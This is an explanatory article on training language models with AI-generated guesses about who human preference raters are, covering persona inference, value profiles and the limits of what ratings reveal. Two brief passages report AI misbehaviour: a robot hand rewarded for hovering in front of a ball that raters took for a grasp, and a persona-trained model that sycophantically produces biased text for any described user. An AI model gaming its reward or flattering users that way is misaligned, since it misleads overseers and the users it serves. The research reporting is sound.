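# Risks of training on AI-generated hypotheses about who human raters are

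## What ratings leave out and how a model's guess about the rater fills the gap

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human ratings. A rater, or annotator, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model towards the kind of answer people pick. Some raters are paid workers, some are research participants, and some are ordinary users of a chatbot. The record usually contains little besides the choice. Researchers have therefore begun to ask language models to guess who the rater was, what they value and why they chose as they did, and to use these guesses in training.

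A good guess about the rater would help fill in what ratings leave out, but a bad guess looks just like a good one in the training data.

### From a click to a trained model

The basic record is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard method into three steps. Developers collect the ratings, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model against the reward model.

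A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score. No one supplies the right number, since the raters gave only comparisons. Developers link scores to comparisons through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out in this form:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

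Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, r is the score, and σ is an S-shaped function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

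Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. For each pair it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of it from before, and β a constant. In words: make the chosen response more likely than it used to be, relative to the rejected one.

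Both formulas include a prompt and two responses, but neither has a term for the rater. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that, as a result, existing methods treat a 3–2 split among five raters over a pair exactly like a 5–0 vote.

### What the record omits

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets available for analysis typically include the prompt, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater ID. They usually lack the rater's workload, breaks, time on task and earlier exposure to unpleasant material. The paper proposes an audit for the effects of strain on raters and does not show that such effects exist, but its account of what the datasets lack does not depend on them.

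Documentation of raters is patchy elsewhere too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing. The papers reported the source of recruits for 90.4% of tasks, the raters' language proficiency for 24.0%, and any training for 18.7%. A language model extracted these figures, and it matched a reference set settled by humans about as well as human readers matched one another. The true rates may be lower, because the audit selected papers by keywords such as "human evaluation", which favors papers that feature their annotation prominently.

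The reason for a rater's choice is the hardest part to recover. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how a judgment about many qualities is reduced to a single comparison, and the model cannot identify which quality decided it.

Some datasets are exceptions because they include the reasons or instructions behind the ratings. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has raters explain each preference in writing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who were told to follow their own opinion instead of an outside standard, so anyone using the data knows at least what a rating was meant to express.

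### Why developers want the missing part

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is not given to the reward model. Their example is a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even to students who depend on it.

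Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such mixed data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking doesn't reflect how much each person gains or loses. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose one unit of usefulness when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain a hundred. Mentioning the grant is worth 19.2 units per customer on average, but the answer that mentions it loses four comparisons out of five, so the reward model ranks it lower.

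If the record included income, the chatbot could show the grant to the people who need it. This is the argument for personalization, and for taking disagreement seriously instead of averaging it away. Disagreement is common. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters, or between raters and researchers, and note that current techniques treat the differences as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this produces a model built for an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model gives everyone direct answers.

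Developers also want to correct for raters' mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it seemed to be holding it. Training on that approval without correction rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could treat the approval as a reward for grasping instead. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they concede that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly.

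Researchers can ask raters for their reasons, as *PrivacyAlign* did. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) infer reasons with a language model in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, but suggest that specialized fields may need to ask raters directly. Asking takes time and money, and the raters behind an old anonymous dataset can't be reached, but a model can still produce a reason for every pair in it.

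### Four kinds of guess

A rater hypothesis is a model's written guess about who a rater is, what they value, or why they gave a rating.

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers to a question about what happens to the deposit on a rented flat when the tenancy ends. One gives the rule in two lines: the landlord must return the deposit, less fair deductions, which the tenant can dispute. The other fills a page, with deadlines, the evidence to keep and the steps for bringing a dispute. The rater picks the short answer. A language model prompted to explain the choice might generate the hypothesis that the rater reads English as a second language, is short of time, thinks the long answer is wrong, or clicked carelessly without reading.

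"Reads English as a second language" is a guess about which group a rater belongs to, and it explains the rater's choice only when combined with a generalization about what such readers like.

"Short of time" belongs with values and tastes, but a little awkwardly, because a person in a hurry on Tuesday may love detail on Sunday. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier methods for confusing lasting traits with passing situations.

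The guess that a rater "thinks the long answer wrong" concerns what the rater believes about the question. Lang and Forré would like to know the same kind of thing about the people watching the robot hand.

Calling a rater "careless" is a judgment about motive or reliability. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) make this kind of judgment with statistics instead of a language model. They give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1 and assume that the user prefers model A's response to model B's with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of all people who would prefer it. If p is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks A's response 80% of the time, a half-attentive user 65%, and a user with η = 0 50%. Users who seldom favor the stronger model therefore look inattentive, and Cai and Li exclude their ratings.

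The type of guess a model makes about a rater changes how the rater's click should be interpreted. If the model guesses at the rater's group or taste, the click still counts as a preference, and the only question is whose. If the guess is about the rater's beliefs, the click counts as a preference for something other than what was on the screen. If the guess is that the rater was careless, the click doesn't express a preference.

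### Four uses in training

The mildest use of a model's guess about the rater is as an extra input to another model. Balepur and colleagues have a model infer a persona, a short description of a person who would prefer a given response, and add it to the prompt. They then train a second model to produce the chosen response from the prompt and persona. After training, a real user's own description can replace the inferred persona.

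A reward model can also take a guess about the rater as context, so that the same answer scores differently for different people. EpiPersona does this, though the personas it passes to the reward model are learned codes, not sentences. *P-GenRM* (2026) infers a persona and scoring criteria.

Simulated ratings go further by adding choices that no human made. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) built 10,000 preference pairs by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer with and without a given persona, then marking the answer written with the persona as chosen. The personas came from ready-made profiles, but the same method could use a persona guessed from a rating.

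The remaining use is to weight or drop ratings. Huang and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of votes and give more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree. One of the methods in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses in place of a human. If the judge scores the rejected response higher, the method deletes or reverses the human label. In effect, it treats the rater as mistaken, although nobody has marked the pair that way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in two datasets flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

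### What each guess does to the tenancy pair

Suppose the developer accepts the guess that the rater was "short of time" and adds a line to the prompt such as "The user is in a hurry and prefers brief answers", with the two-line answer as the target. This is nearly harmless even if the rater was not in a hurry, because the model learns to be brief with people who say they are, and most of them probably do want brief answers. The same guess is more harmful as context for a reward model that scores answers for this particular rater, who may then get two-line answers about tax and medication too.

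If the guess is instead that the rater "reads English as a second language", the training example keeps the same format but teaches the model to give second-language readers two lines. Those readers may have preferred the full page in plainer words. That page includes the deadlines and the dispute procedure, which a tenant who struggles with official English may need more than most. If the developer also generates simulated ratings from the guess, one click by a rater who may be a native speaker can turn into a thousand pairs about second-language readers. Balepur and colleagues recognize this danger and ask their models for broad traits, such as interests and information needs, instead of protected attributes such as race.

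Suppose the model guesses that the rater rejected the long answer because they thought it was wrong, not because it was long. If the answer did give a wrong deadline, the pair should count against the error, and the developer could fix the deadline and expect the rater to choose the long version. If the answer was right and the rater was mistaken, then by Lang and Forré's reasoning the rater was voting for accuracy, even though they rejected the accurate answer. The developer then has grounds to reverse the label, which would count the rater's vote in favor of the answer they rejected, based on a guess about why they rejected it.

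And if the rater was careless, the pair goes out, or stays in with a weight near zero.

So one click can teach brevity for the hurried, brevity for second-language readers, a full page for everyone, or nothing.

### Three ways to go wrong

Stereotyping occurs when the model treats group membership as more informative about a person than it is, or attributes views to the group that its members do not hold. Circularity occurs when the evidence used to check a guess comes from the model that produced it, or from another model that shares its errors. Self-confirmation occurs when acting or training on a guess produces data that agree with it, whether or not the guess was true.

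Stereotyping and circular checking are separate problems. Suppose a model guesses that a rater is a second-language speaker only because the rater prefers short answers. A researcher then asks the rater, who turns out to be a native speaker. The guess was a stereotype, but the check was not circular, and it showed that the guess was wrong.

Suppose the model guesses that the rater was short of time, and the developer tests this by asking another copy of the model whether a hurried person would pick the two-line answer. The copy answers yes. Even if the guess is true, the copy's answer is no evidence about this rater, because it would have answered yes just as readily about someone with plenty of time.

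A guess about raters can seem to confirm itself even if it involves no group stereotype and no model is used to check it. Suppose a developer decides that people who choose very short answers are careless and drops their ratings. The remaining ratings favor long answers more strongly, so the next person who chooses a very short one differs more from the rest of the data and looks even more careless. Repeated over several generations of models, this can resemble model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose quality or variety.

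## Methods that infer a persona or a set of values from ratings

Although guesses about raters can fail in all these ways, developers have a reason to use a description inferred from someone's ratings if it predicts that person's next rating better than no description does, or helps a model write answers the person likes more. Much of the evidence that such descriptions help comes from three methods published in 2025. One uses a single choice by an unknown person, another uses a batch of ratings by one person, and the third uses the handful of choices that a typical chatbot user makes.

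### A persona for each side of a pair

Balepur and colleagues describe their method as abductive reasoning, which means working back from an outcome to something that would explain it. The model receives five solved examples, each with a question, the chosen response, the rejected response and a persona, and then a new pair without a persona. It must write the missing persona in the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". The persona must describe high-level characteristics and may not copy phrases from the responses, because the easiest persona to write would otherwise be a person who likes exactly that response.

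Then the researchers swap the labels and run the same pair again, so that the model describes someone who would prefer the losing response. For the tenancy pair, the first run might produce a busy user who prefers a direct answer, and the second a cautious user who wants every deadline spelled out. The paper's example is a question about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer the direct answer, but a practical person might prefer the other one, which also covers packaging. Ordinary training uses the answer that person prefers only as an example of what the model should move away from.

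The "user" in these sentences is hypothetical. In all four datasets, the persona describes someone who *might* prefer the response, and Balepur and colleagues don't claim that any actual rater fits the description. In Stanford Human Preferences, the chosen response is the Reddit answer with more upvotes, so the rater is a crowd. They used that dataset to test inference and left it out of training. The other three contain advice questions (BeaverTails), conversations with an assistant (from Anthropic) and memory aids for learning vocabulary (Mnemonic).

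The researchers had no real raters to compare against, so they tested whether each persona fits the response. GPT-4o reads the question, both responses and the persona, and picks the response that such a person would prefer. Personas written by Meta's Llama 405B passed this test 91% of the time, and GPT-4o agreed with three PhD students in 90% of cases. Accuracy differed by only six percentage points between personas for chosen responses and those for rejected ones. The students also rated 80 personas. They found both kinds plausible, but expected those for rejected responses to describe fewer people.

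A persona that amounts to "prefers concise answers" will pass this test whenever one answer is shorter, whoever the rater was. The small gap suggests that rejected responses meet real, if less common, needs, which is how Balepur and colleagues interpret it. But it also means that the model can explain the opposite of the recorded choice almost as convincingly as the choice itself, so the fact that an explanation is convincing is weak evidence that it is right.

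### Training on the personas

For the training stage, Llama 405B wrote personas for 3,836 pairs from the three remaining datasets. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama 8B, on the reverse task of producing a suitable response from a question and a persona. They fine-tuned it on the chosen responses and then applied DPO, using the standard formula except that x is the question with the persona attached.

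This training used only the personas for chosen responses. Adding the rejected responses and their personas helped little, apparently because those responses are worse on average. Someone who prefers the rejected response might be happiest with a third response that isn't in the data.

Balepur and colleagues compared a model trained with personas against the obvious baseline, a model trained with ordinary DPO and given the persona in its prompt. An LLM judge, Prometheus, chose between the two models' answers. On personalization, the model trained with personas won 45.8% of comparisons and lost 26.7%, and the rest were ties. On general quality, it won 39.3% and lost 31.5%. A combined score, which excludes ties and averages the net gain on both measures, was about 23 points for personas inferred from rejected responses and 13 for those inferred from chosen ones. Ordinary DPO trains a model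 towards what the majority chose, so it makes sense that it does worst with uncommon tastes.

However, Prometheus agreed with two of the paper's authors on personalization only 62% of the time. Judging personalization is also hard for newer models. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of personalized responses, and their scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, comparable to that of strong LLM judges such as GPT-5.4. Even trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

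The human study therefore matters more than its size suggests. Eight students wrote 144 personas for questions they might ask a chatbot, and rated both models' answers from 1 to 5. They found the persona-trained model significantly more personalized and no worse at answering on the BeaverTails questions, but the improvement was minor on the Anthropic questions. Each student wrote three personas per question, so not all of the personas can describe the student who wrote them, but both the personas and the ratings came from people. The persona-trained model had trained only on machine-written personas, and it could still serve needs that people described in their own words.

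Each persona is inferred from a single pair, but a model would need many pairs to learn that somebody wants short answers about news and long ones about food. Balepur and colleagues saw no protected attributes in the personas, but they had instructed the model to avoid them, so their results don't show how the method behaves without that instruction. They also report that the trained model is sycophantic. It treats every persona as harmless and goes along with it, so someone can get inaccurate or biased text by describing a user who would like it.

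### Value profiles and how much they predict

Predicting what a particular person will choose is a harder test, and it requires several ratings from that person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) do this with an encoder model and a decoder model. The encoder takes some of a rater's past ratings and generates a value profile, a free-text summary of the values that seem to underlie them. The decoder takes the profile and a new item, and outputs a probability for each possible rating. In one example, about whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the decoder assigns 94% to "immoral" when the profile puts the collective good first and 92% to "moral" when the profile stresses individual liberty.

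Only the decoder is trained. The encoder is a language model with a fixed prompt, which helps keep the profiles in plain English rather than in a code that only the two models can interpret. Half of the raters supply the training data, and the other half are used for testing. For each rater in the test half, the encoder receives some of the person's ratings and the decoder predicts the rest.

To measure how much a profile helps, Sorensen and colleagues train a second decoder that gets no information about the rater, and compare the two. In slightly simplified notation:

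$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[-\log_2 p_{\varnothing}(y_{ij}\mid x_j)\Big]\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[-\log_2 p_{g}(y_{ij}\mid x_j, g_i)\Big]$$

Here y_ij is the rating that person i gave to item x_j, g_i is the description of that person, N is the number of held-out ratings, and the p's are the probabilities that the two decoders gave to the rating the person chose. Each sum is an average surprise, in bits. The difference is the usable information in the description, which is how much lower the average is for the decoder that has the description.

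Suppose a rater has marked a chatbot's reply as toxic. A decoder with no information about the rater gave that rating a probability of 50%, which makes the surprise 1 bit. A decoder given the rater's past ratings gave it 80%, for a surprise of 0.32 bits, so the past ratings reduced the surprise by 0.68 bits. A decoder given the value profile instead gave it 70%, for a surprise of 0.51 bits, a reduction of 0.49. The profile therefore preserved 0.49/0.68, or about 72%, of the usable information in the past ratings. If the rater had marked the reply as harmless, to which the profile decoder gave only 30%, the surprise would have been 1.74 bits, and the profile would have increased it by 0.74. A misleading profile loses more bits than an equally confident correct one gains, so a profile can't score well on this measure just by making the decoder more confident.

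Sorensen and colleagues applied the measure to six datasets covering American survey opinions (OpinionQA), hate speech, toxicity in chatbot conversations (DICES), moral judgments (ValuePrism), British political opinions, and preferences between chatbot responses (PRISM). On the four largest, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Past ratings generally predicted best, followed by profiles and then demographics. OpinionQA was the exception, because political affiliation strongly predicts how someone answers a political survey. On the other datasets, a full set of demographic details added little, although the best predictions generally came from combining them with the profile.

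When the researchers grouped raters by which profile best predicted their responses, the OpinionQA groups largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives, although the encoder was never given anyone's politics. On DICES, demographics were spread almost evenly across the groups, which differed in how much offensive language they tolerated. So the profiles reflected a demographic division only where it mattered to the responses.

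The 70% figure is weaker evidence about chatbot training than it might seem. PRISM is the only one of the six datasets with the kind of preference pairs that developers train on, and it is one of the two small datasets whose results Sorensen and colleagues treat as noisy. In ValuePrism, one of the four large datasets, each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person.

Quality also depends on the model that writes the profile. Google's smaller Gemma models wrote profiles that gave no significant help on DICES. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile that a Llama 3.2 model wrote from 50 of one annotator's labels, in a task where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. According to the profile, this annotator tends to choose "contradiction" when the text and the statement have opposing meanings, which would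 be true of any annotator who followed the instructions.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that profiles are "guesses about the underlying values that people may hold", and that the encoder may pick arbitrarily among values that fit the same ratings. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) avoids this by asking people, taking its profiles from a 57-item questionnaire filled in by 959 Americans. Respondents rated how similar a series of described people were to themselves. These ratings give a score for each of 19 values, relative to the respondent's own average.

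### Testing explanations before writing the persona

Few chatbot users leave enough ratings for a good profile. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) profiles people who have often given only 5 to 15 preferences, and it adds a filter for bad guesses about them.

A language model first reads a pair of responses that the user has compared, without seeing which one the user chose. It reasons about which one the user might prefer and why, then predicts the choice. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the reasoning. The method repeats this process ten times on random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict held-out choices by the same user. The model then writes a persona from these explanations. With the persona in the prompt, the method selects as examples the pairs that most improve predictions of the held-out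 choices. The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of an LLM judge that predicts what this user will prefer.

Checking guesses against choices the user really made is clearly better than asking another model whether they sound right. But with so few choices, baseless guesses can pass by chance. An explanation with no predictive value still leads to the right one of two responses half the time. With four held-back pairs, a set of such explanations gets all four right one time in sixteen. If ten such sets are compared, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%.

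Ryan and colleagues tested the finished prompts on further choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and by 723 participants in PRISM. They kept only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed, so accuracy is low throughout. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 70B predicted 56.7% of choices with no information about the user and 57.6% with a running list of notes on the user, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature. The full method reached 62.0%. This is the paper's headline gain of 4.4 points over the notes, though each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The method also beat a plain judge in 12 of 14 comparisons on Qwen, GPT and Gemini models.

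For the 70B model, however, the gain came from the examples, and adding the persona to them did not raise the score. The model scored the same 62.0% with the examples alone. With the persona alone it scored 53.7%, which is lower than its score with no information. Each example includes the model's explanation of the choice as well as the rating. The persona seems more useful to the 8B model, which went from 53.7% to 57.4% with the persona alone, and to 61.6% with both persona and examples when it used instructions tuned on the larger model.

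A reward model with no personal information did better than all of these prompts. The 70B version, fine-tuned on thousands of ordinary choices from the same site, reached 71.5%. Adding personas raised that to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for prompting LLM judges.

### Whether the persona has to be written out

If examples of a person's past choices are enough, a developer could skip the persona and let the model learn from them directly. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 50 famous people, including Bernie Sanders and AI professors. Zephyr, a small open model, received either a few of a person's past choices or a two-paragraph persona inferred from those choices. Without further training, putting either in the prompt only slightly improved its predictions of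 people's preferences. In head-to-head comparisons of its answers, Zephyr won 42% of the time with a persona and 48% without one. But a model trained on many people's preferences, each with a persona attached, won 63% of its comparisons when it had a persona for someone outside its training data, and 47% when it had none. In the tests of preference prediction, inferred personas also led to better predictions for new people than raw examples did. Personas written by GPT-4 led to better predictions than those written by Zephyr, which barely resembled the right person more than a random one.

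So written personas can be useful if a capable model writes them and the model that reads them has learned how to use them. But the evidence is unusual because it doesn't include ratings from the famous people themselves. GPT-4 decided which answers each of them would like, and human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time.

In two studies from 2026 that use records of real behavior, the written description also works better. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) predicts which arguments will persuade a given person. Generated profiles did substantially better than the person's latest 10 to 500 raw records, and adding more raw records made the predictions worse. Sorensen and colleagues found instead that past ratings beat profiles, but both results can be true because how much information is usable depends on the model reading it. A profile can't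 contain more about a person than the records it summarizes, yet it may be in a form that a model handles better than 500 raw records.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) found that personas inferred from shoppers' behavior predicted their actions at least as well as personas built from sources such as interviews and personality tests. The margin was 50.6%, but the paper notes that some of it may come from the inferred personas being in a format closer to the prediction task. It also reports that methods that settled on a single interpretation of ambiguous behavior labeled every careful shopper an anxious introvert and made predictions opposite to the truth.

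SynthesizeMe did less well in other tests from 2026. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), an LLM judge given SynthesizeMe's personas chose among 64 candidate texts for each user, and success was measured by word overlap with a reference text. The judge captured 1–2% of the possible improvement, which is close to choosing at random, and a judge without a persona did no worse. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that reward models with SynthesizeMe beat plain ones by only about one point. Two methods that represent the user as numbers instead of text did better by 5 to 9 points in two of the three subject areas. However, that benchmark has one query per user, so it is a poor test of SynthesizeMe, which draws on several. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra preference.

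Several newer systems train the model that infers the persona or values, which Balepur, Sorensen and Ryan and their colleagues leave unchanged. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the written summary of a user's preferences. *P-GenRM*, from Alibaba, rewards its model when the persona and scoring criteria it writes lead it to rank the response the user chose above the other. An LLM judge adds a reward for covering the user's stated preferences, or synthetic ones, and a final round of training on harder pairs drops the judge. In use, the system writes several personas for the same user, averages the resulting scores, and mixes in scores based on similar users, so that no single guess decides the result. It improved on earlier methods by 2.31% on average, and the averaging added about 3% more.

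*From Weights to Words* (2026) also avoids relying on a single guess. Its prompts call for several distinct reasons why someone might choose A over B and an equal number for choosing B over A, with an optional sketch of the kind of person who would hold each reason. *EpiPersona* builds on the inference methods of Balepur, Ryan and their colleagues, but people can't read its learned codes the way they can read a written persona.

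### The case for inferring

A developer who trains on pooled ratings without guessing who the raters are still favors the majority, as with the college chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant. Sorting raters by demographics invites stereotyping more directly than inferring from their behavior does, and it tends to predict their choices less accurately. On PRISM, Llama 70B correctly predicted 54.4% of choices with no information about the user, 53.9% with the user's demographics, and 57.0% with SynthesizeMe's persona and examples. A developer worried about stereotypes therefore has some reason to prefer descriptions based on raters' behavior.

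A guess about a rater can help tailor answers even if it is wrong about that rater, as the tenancy pair showed, so long as it links a kind of need to a response that meets it. Inference from rejected responses also finds minority needs in data that ordinary training would use only to steer the model away from meeting them. Both approaches work on existing datasets and don't require anyone to collect sensitive details about the raters.

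People can also inspect a written description. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could read and edit their own value profiles, and argue that it may be fairer to represent someone by values they would endorse on reflection than by a group they never chose to join. For example, a rater could replace "dislikes long answers" with "was in a hurry". The argument is attractive for products with returning users, but it barely applies to anonymous raters in an old dataset, because they will never see what a model has written about them.

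### What each method checks against real ratings

| Method | Basis of the guess | What people's own choices or ratings test | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | One preference pair, sometimes from a crowd | Whether eight students find the tailored answers better | Whether the original rater resembled the persona |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Several ratings by one rater | Whether the profile predicts the same rater's other ratings | Whether the rater holds those values |
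| Ryan and colleagues | Usually 5 to 15 pairs by one user | Which explanations survive, and whether the final prompt predicts further choices | Whether the user chose for the reasons given |
| *P-GenRM* | A user's past choices, plus stated preferences if there are any | Whether the scores favor the response the user chose | Whether the persona is accurate apart from the scores it leads to |

The importance of the last column depends on how the developer uses the guess. A profile that predicts ratings well for the wrong reasons can be good enough for a reward model that only has to rank responses for one user, at least while new questions resemble the ones used to build the profile. If a developer reverses or deletes a rating because of the supposed reason behind it, that reason needs to be correct.

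Of the papers on the three 2025 methods, only SynthesizeMe compared the inferred descriptions with what the raters had said about themselves. When they joined, PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona and statement seemed to come from the same person. With personas written by Llama 70B, it found a strong match for 56.1% of the true pairs, and for about 46% when the researchers paired personas with the statements of randomly chosen users. Most of the agreement therefore comes from wishes that many users share, and details specific to the individual add about ten percentage points.

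## Why the same ratings fit many accounts of the rater

A persona can predict someone's choices without resembling that person, because different people can make the same choices. A rating supports one hypothesis about the rater only to the extent that it would be less likely under rival hypotheses. Often it would be just as likely under several of them, and the result then depends on how probable the model took each hypothesis to be before the rating. More ratings of the same kind don't solve this problem, which is called underdetermination.

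### One rater and three hypotheses

In the tenancy example, a rater picked the two-line answer over the full page. Suppose a model considers three hypotheses: the rater was short of time, reads English as a second language, or clicked carelessly. Before seeing the choice, it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are its priors. Suppose it also expects hurried raters and second-language readers to pick the short answer 80% of the time, and careless raters 50% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis H_i after the choice:

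$$P(H_i \mid \text{short}) = \frac{P(\text{short} \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{short} \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The denominator is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The probability of "short of time" therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.40/0.74, or about 0.54. If the rater makes the short choice on ten similar pairs in a row, each likelihood (0.8 or 0.5) is raised to the tenth power.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a short choice | After one short choice | After ten out of ten |
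|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of time | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Second-language reader | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Careless | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Ten ratings nearly rule out carelessness, but they don't change the ratio between the first two hypotheses. It started at 5 to 3 and would still be 5 to 3 after ten thousand short choices. With those two priors swapped, the model would instead assign 62% probability to the rater reading English as a second language after the same ten ratings.

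The ratings don't even rule out carelessness, except in the form the model evaluated. A rater who always clicks the answer on the left would also choose the short answer ten times out of ten if it happened to be on the left each time.

The 80% figures are also guesses, and an error in them distorts the result more as data accumulates. If second-language readers actually pick the short answer 60% of the time, the probability of that hypothesis after ten short choices is about 3%, not 37%. A language model that writes a persona doesn't do this calculation, but without well-founded estimates of the same numbers, it could only be right by chance.

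### Explanations for either choice

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that many personas can explain the same preference, so they have no single correct persona to compare theirs with. Their example is a person who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The person may want a vegetarian option, like enthusiasm, or like short answers.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the test with GPT-4o checks whether the choice is likely given the persona. The model wrote the persona to fit the choice, so a capable model should pass. The test doesn't check how common such people are among the raters (the prior), or whether another persona would fit equally well. The PhD students' estimates of how many users each persona would describe come closer to a prior, but they are opinions about users in general.

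Since the model could explain the opposite choice too, a convincing persona shows only that explanations are easy to produce. This is useful if the goal is a varied set of imaginary users to train on, as it was for Balepur and colleagues, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know who did the rating.

### What anonymous ratings can establish

So far, one known rater has made all ten choices. Many datasets don't link ratings to raters, and in those it is unclear even what a disagreement means.

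Suppose 70% of ratings favor answer A and 30% favor B. Perhaps 70% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Perhaps everyone leans slightly towards A and would pick it seven times out of ten. Or perhaps 40% prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. A developer should personalize in the first case and average out the noise in the second. In the third, it would be better to ask more questions.

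Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish such cases. They describe each question by three quantities. The average preference μ runs from −1 to 1, and is 0.4 for a 70–30 split. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance between people in how they lean. The last quantity, α, is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. The ratings determine μ and nothing else. Any combination that satisfies

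$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

produces the same data. For the 70–30 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ can be as high as 0.84.

Two changes to data collection fix this. The first is to have some raters answer the same question twice. τ is then twice the gap between how often different raters disagree and how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. With two firm camps, different raters disagree 42% of the time and no rater changes their answer. If instead all raters lean equally towards A, both figures are 42%. The second change is to add a "no preference" button, which reveals α. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable leaning, so people who remember their first answer would look firmer than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to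 match their theory.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument that when raters from hidden groups choose between two options, it can be impossible to separate the groups' preferences, which is a reason to offer a third option. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous preferences from users who differ don't reveal even the average reward across those users.

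Repeated questions and a third button would show a developer that raters differ in a lasting way, but not who the raters are or why they differ.

### Preferences and mistakes

The hypothesis that a rater made a mistake raises a deeper difficulty. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer what someone wants from what they do, studied this difficulty before anyone used language models to explain ratings.

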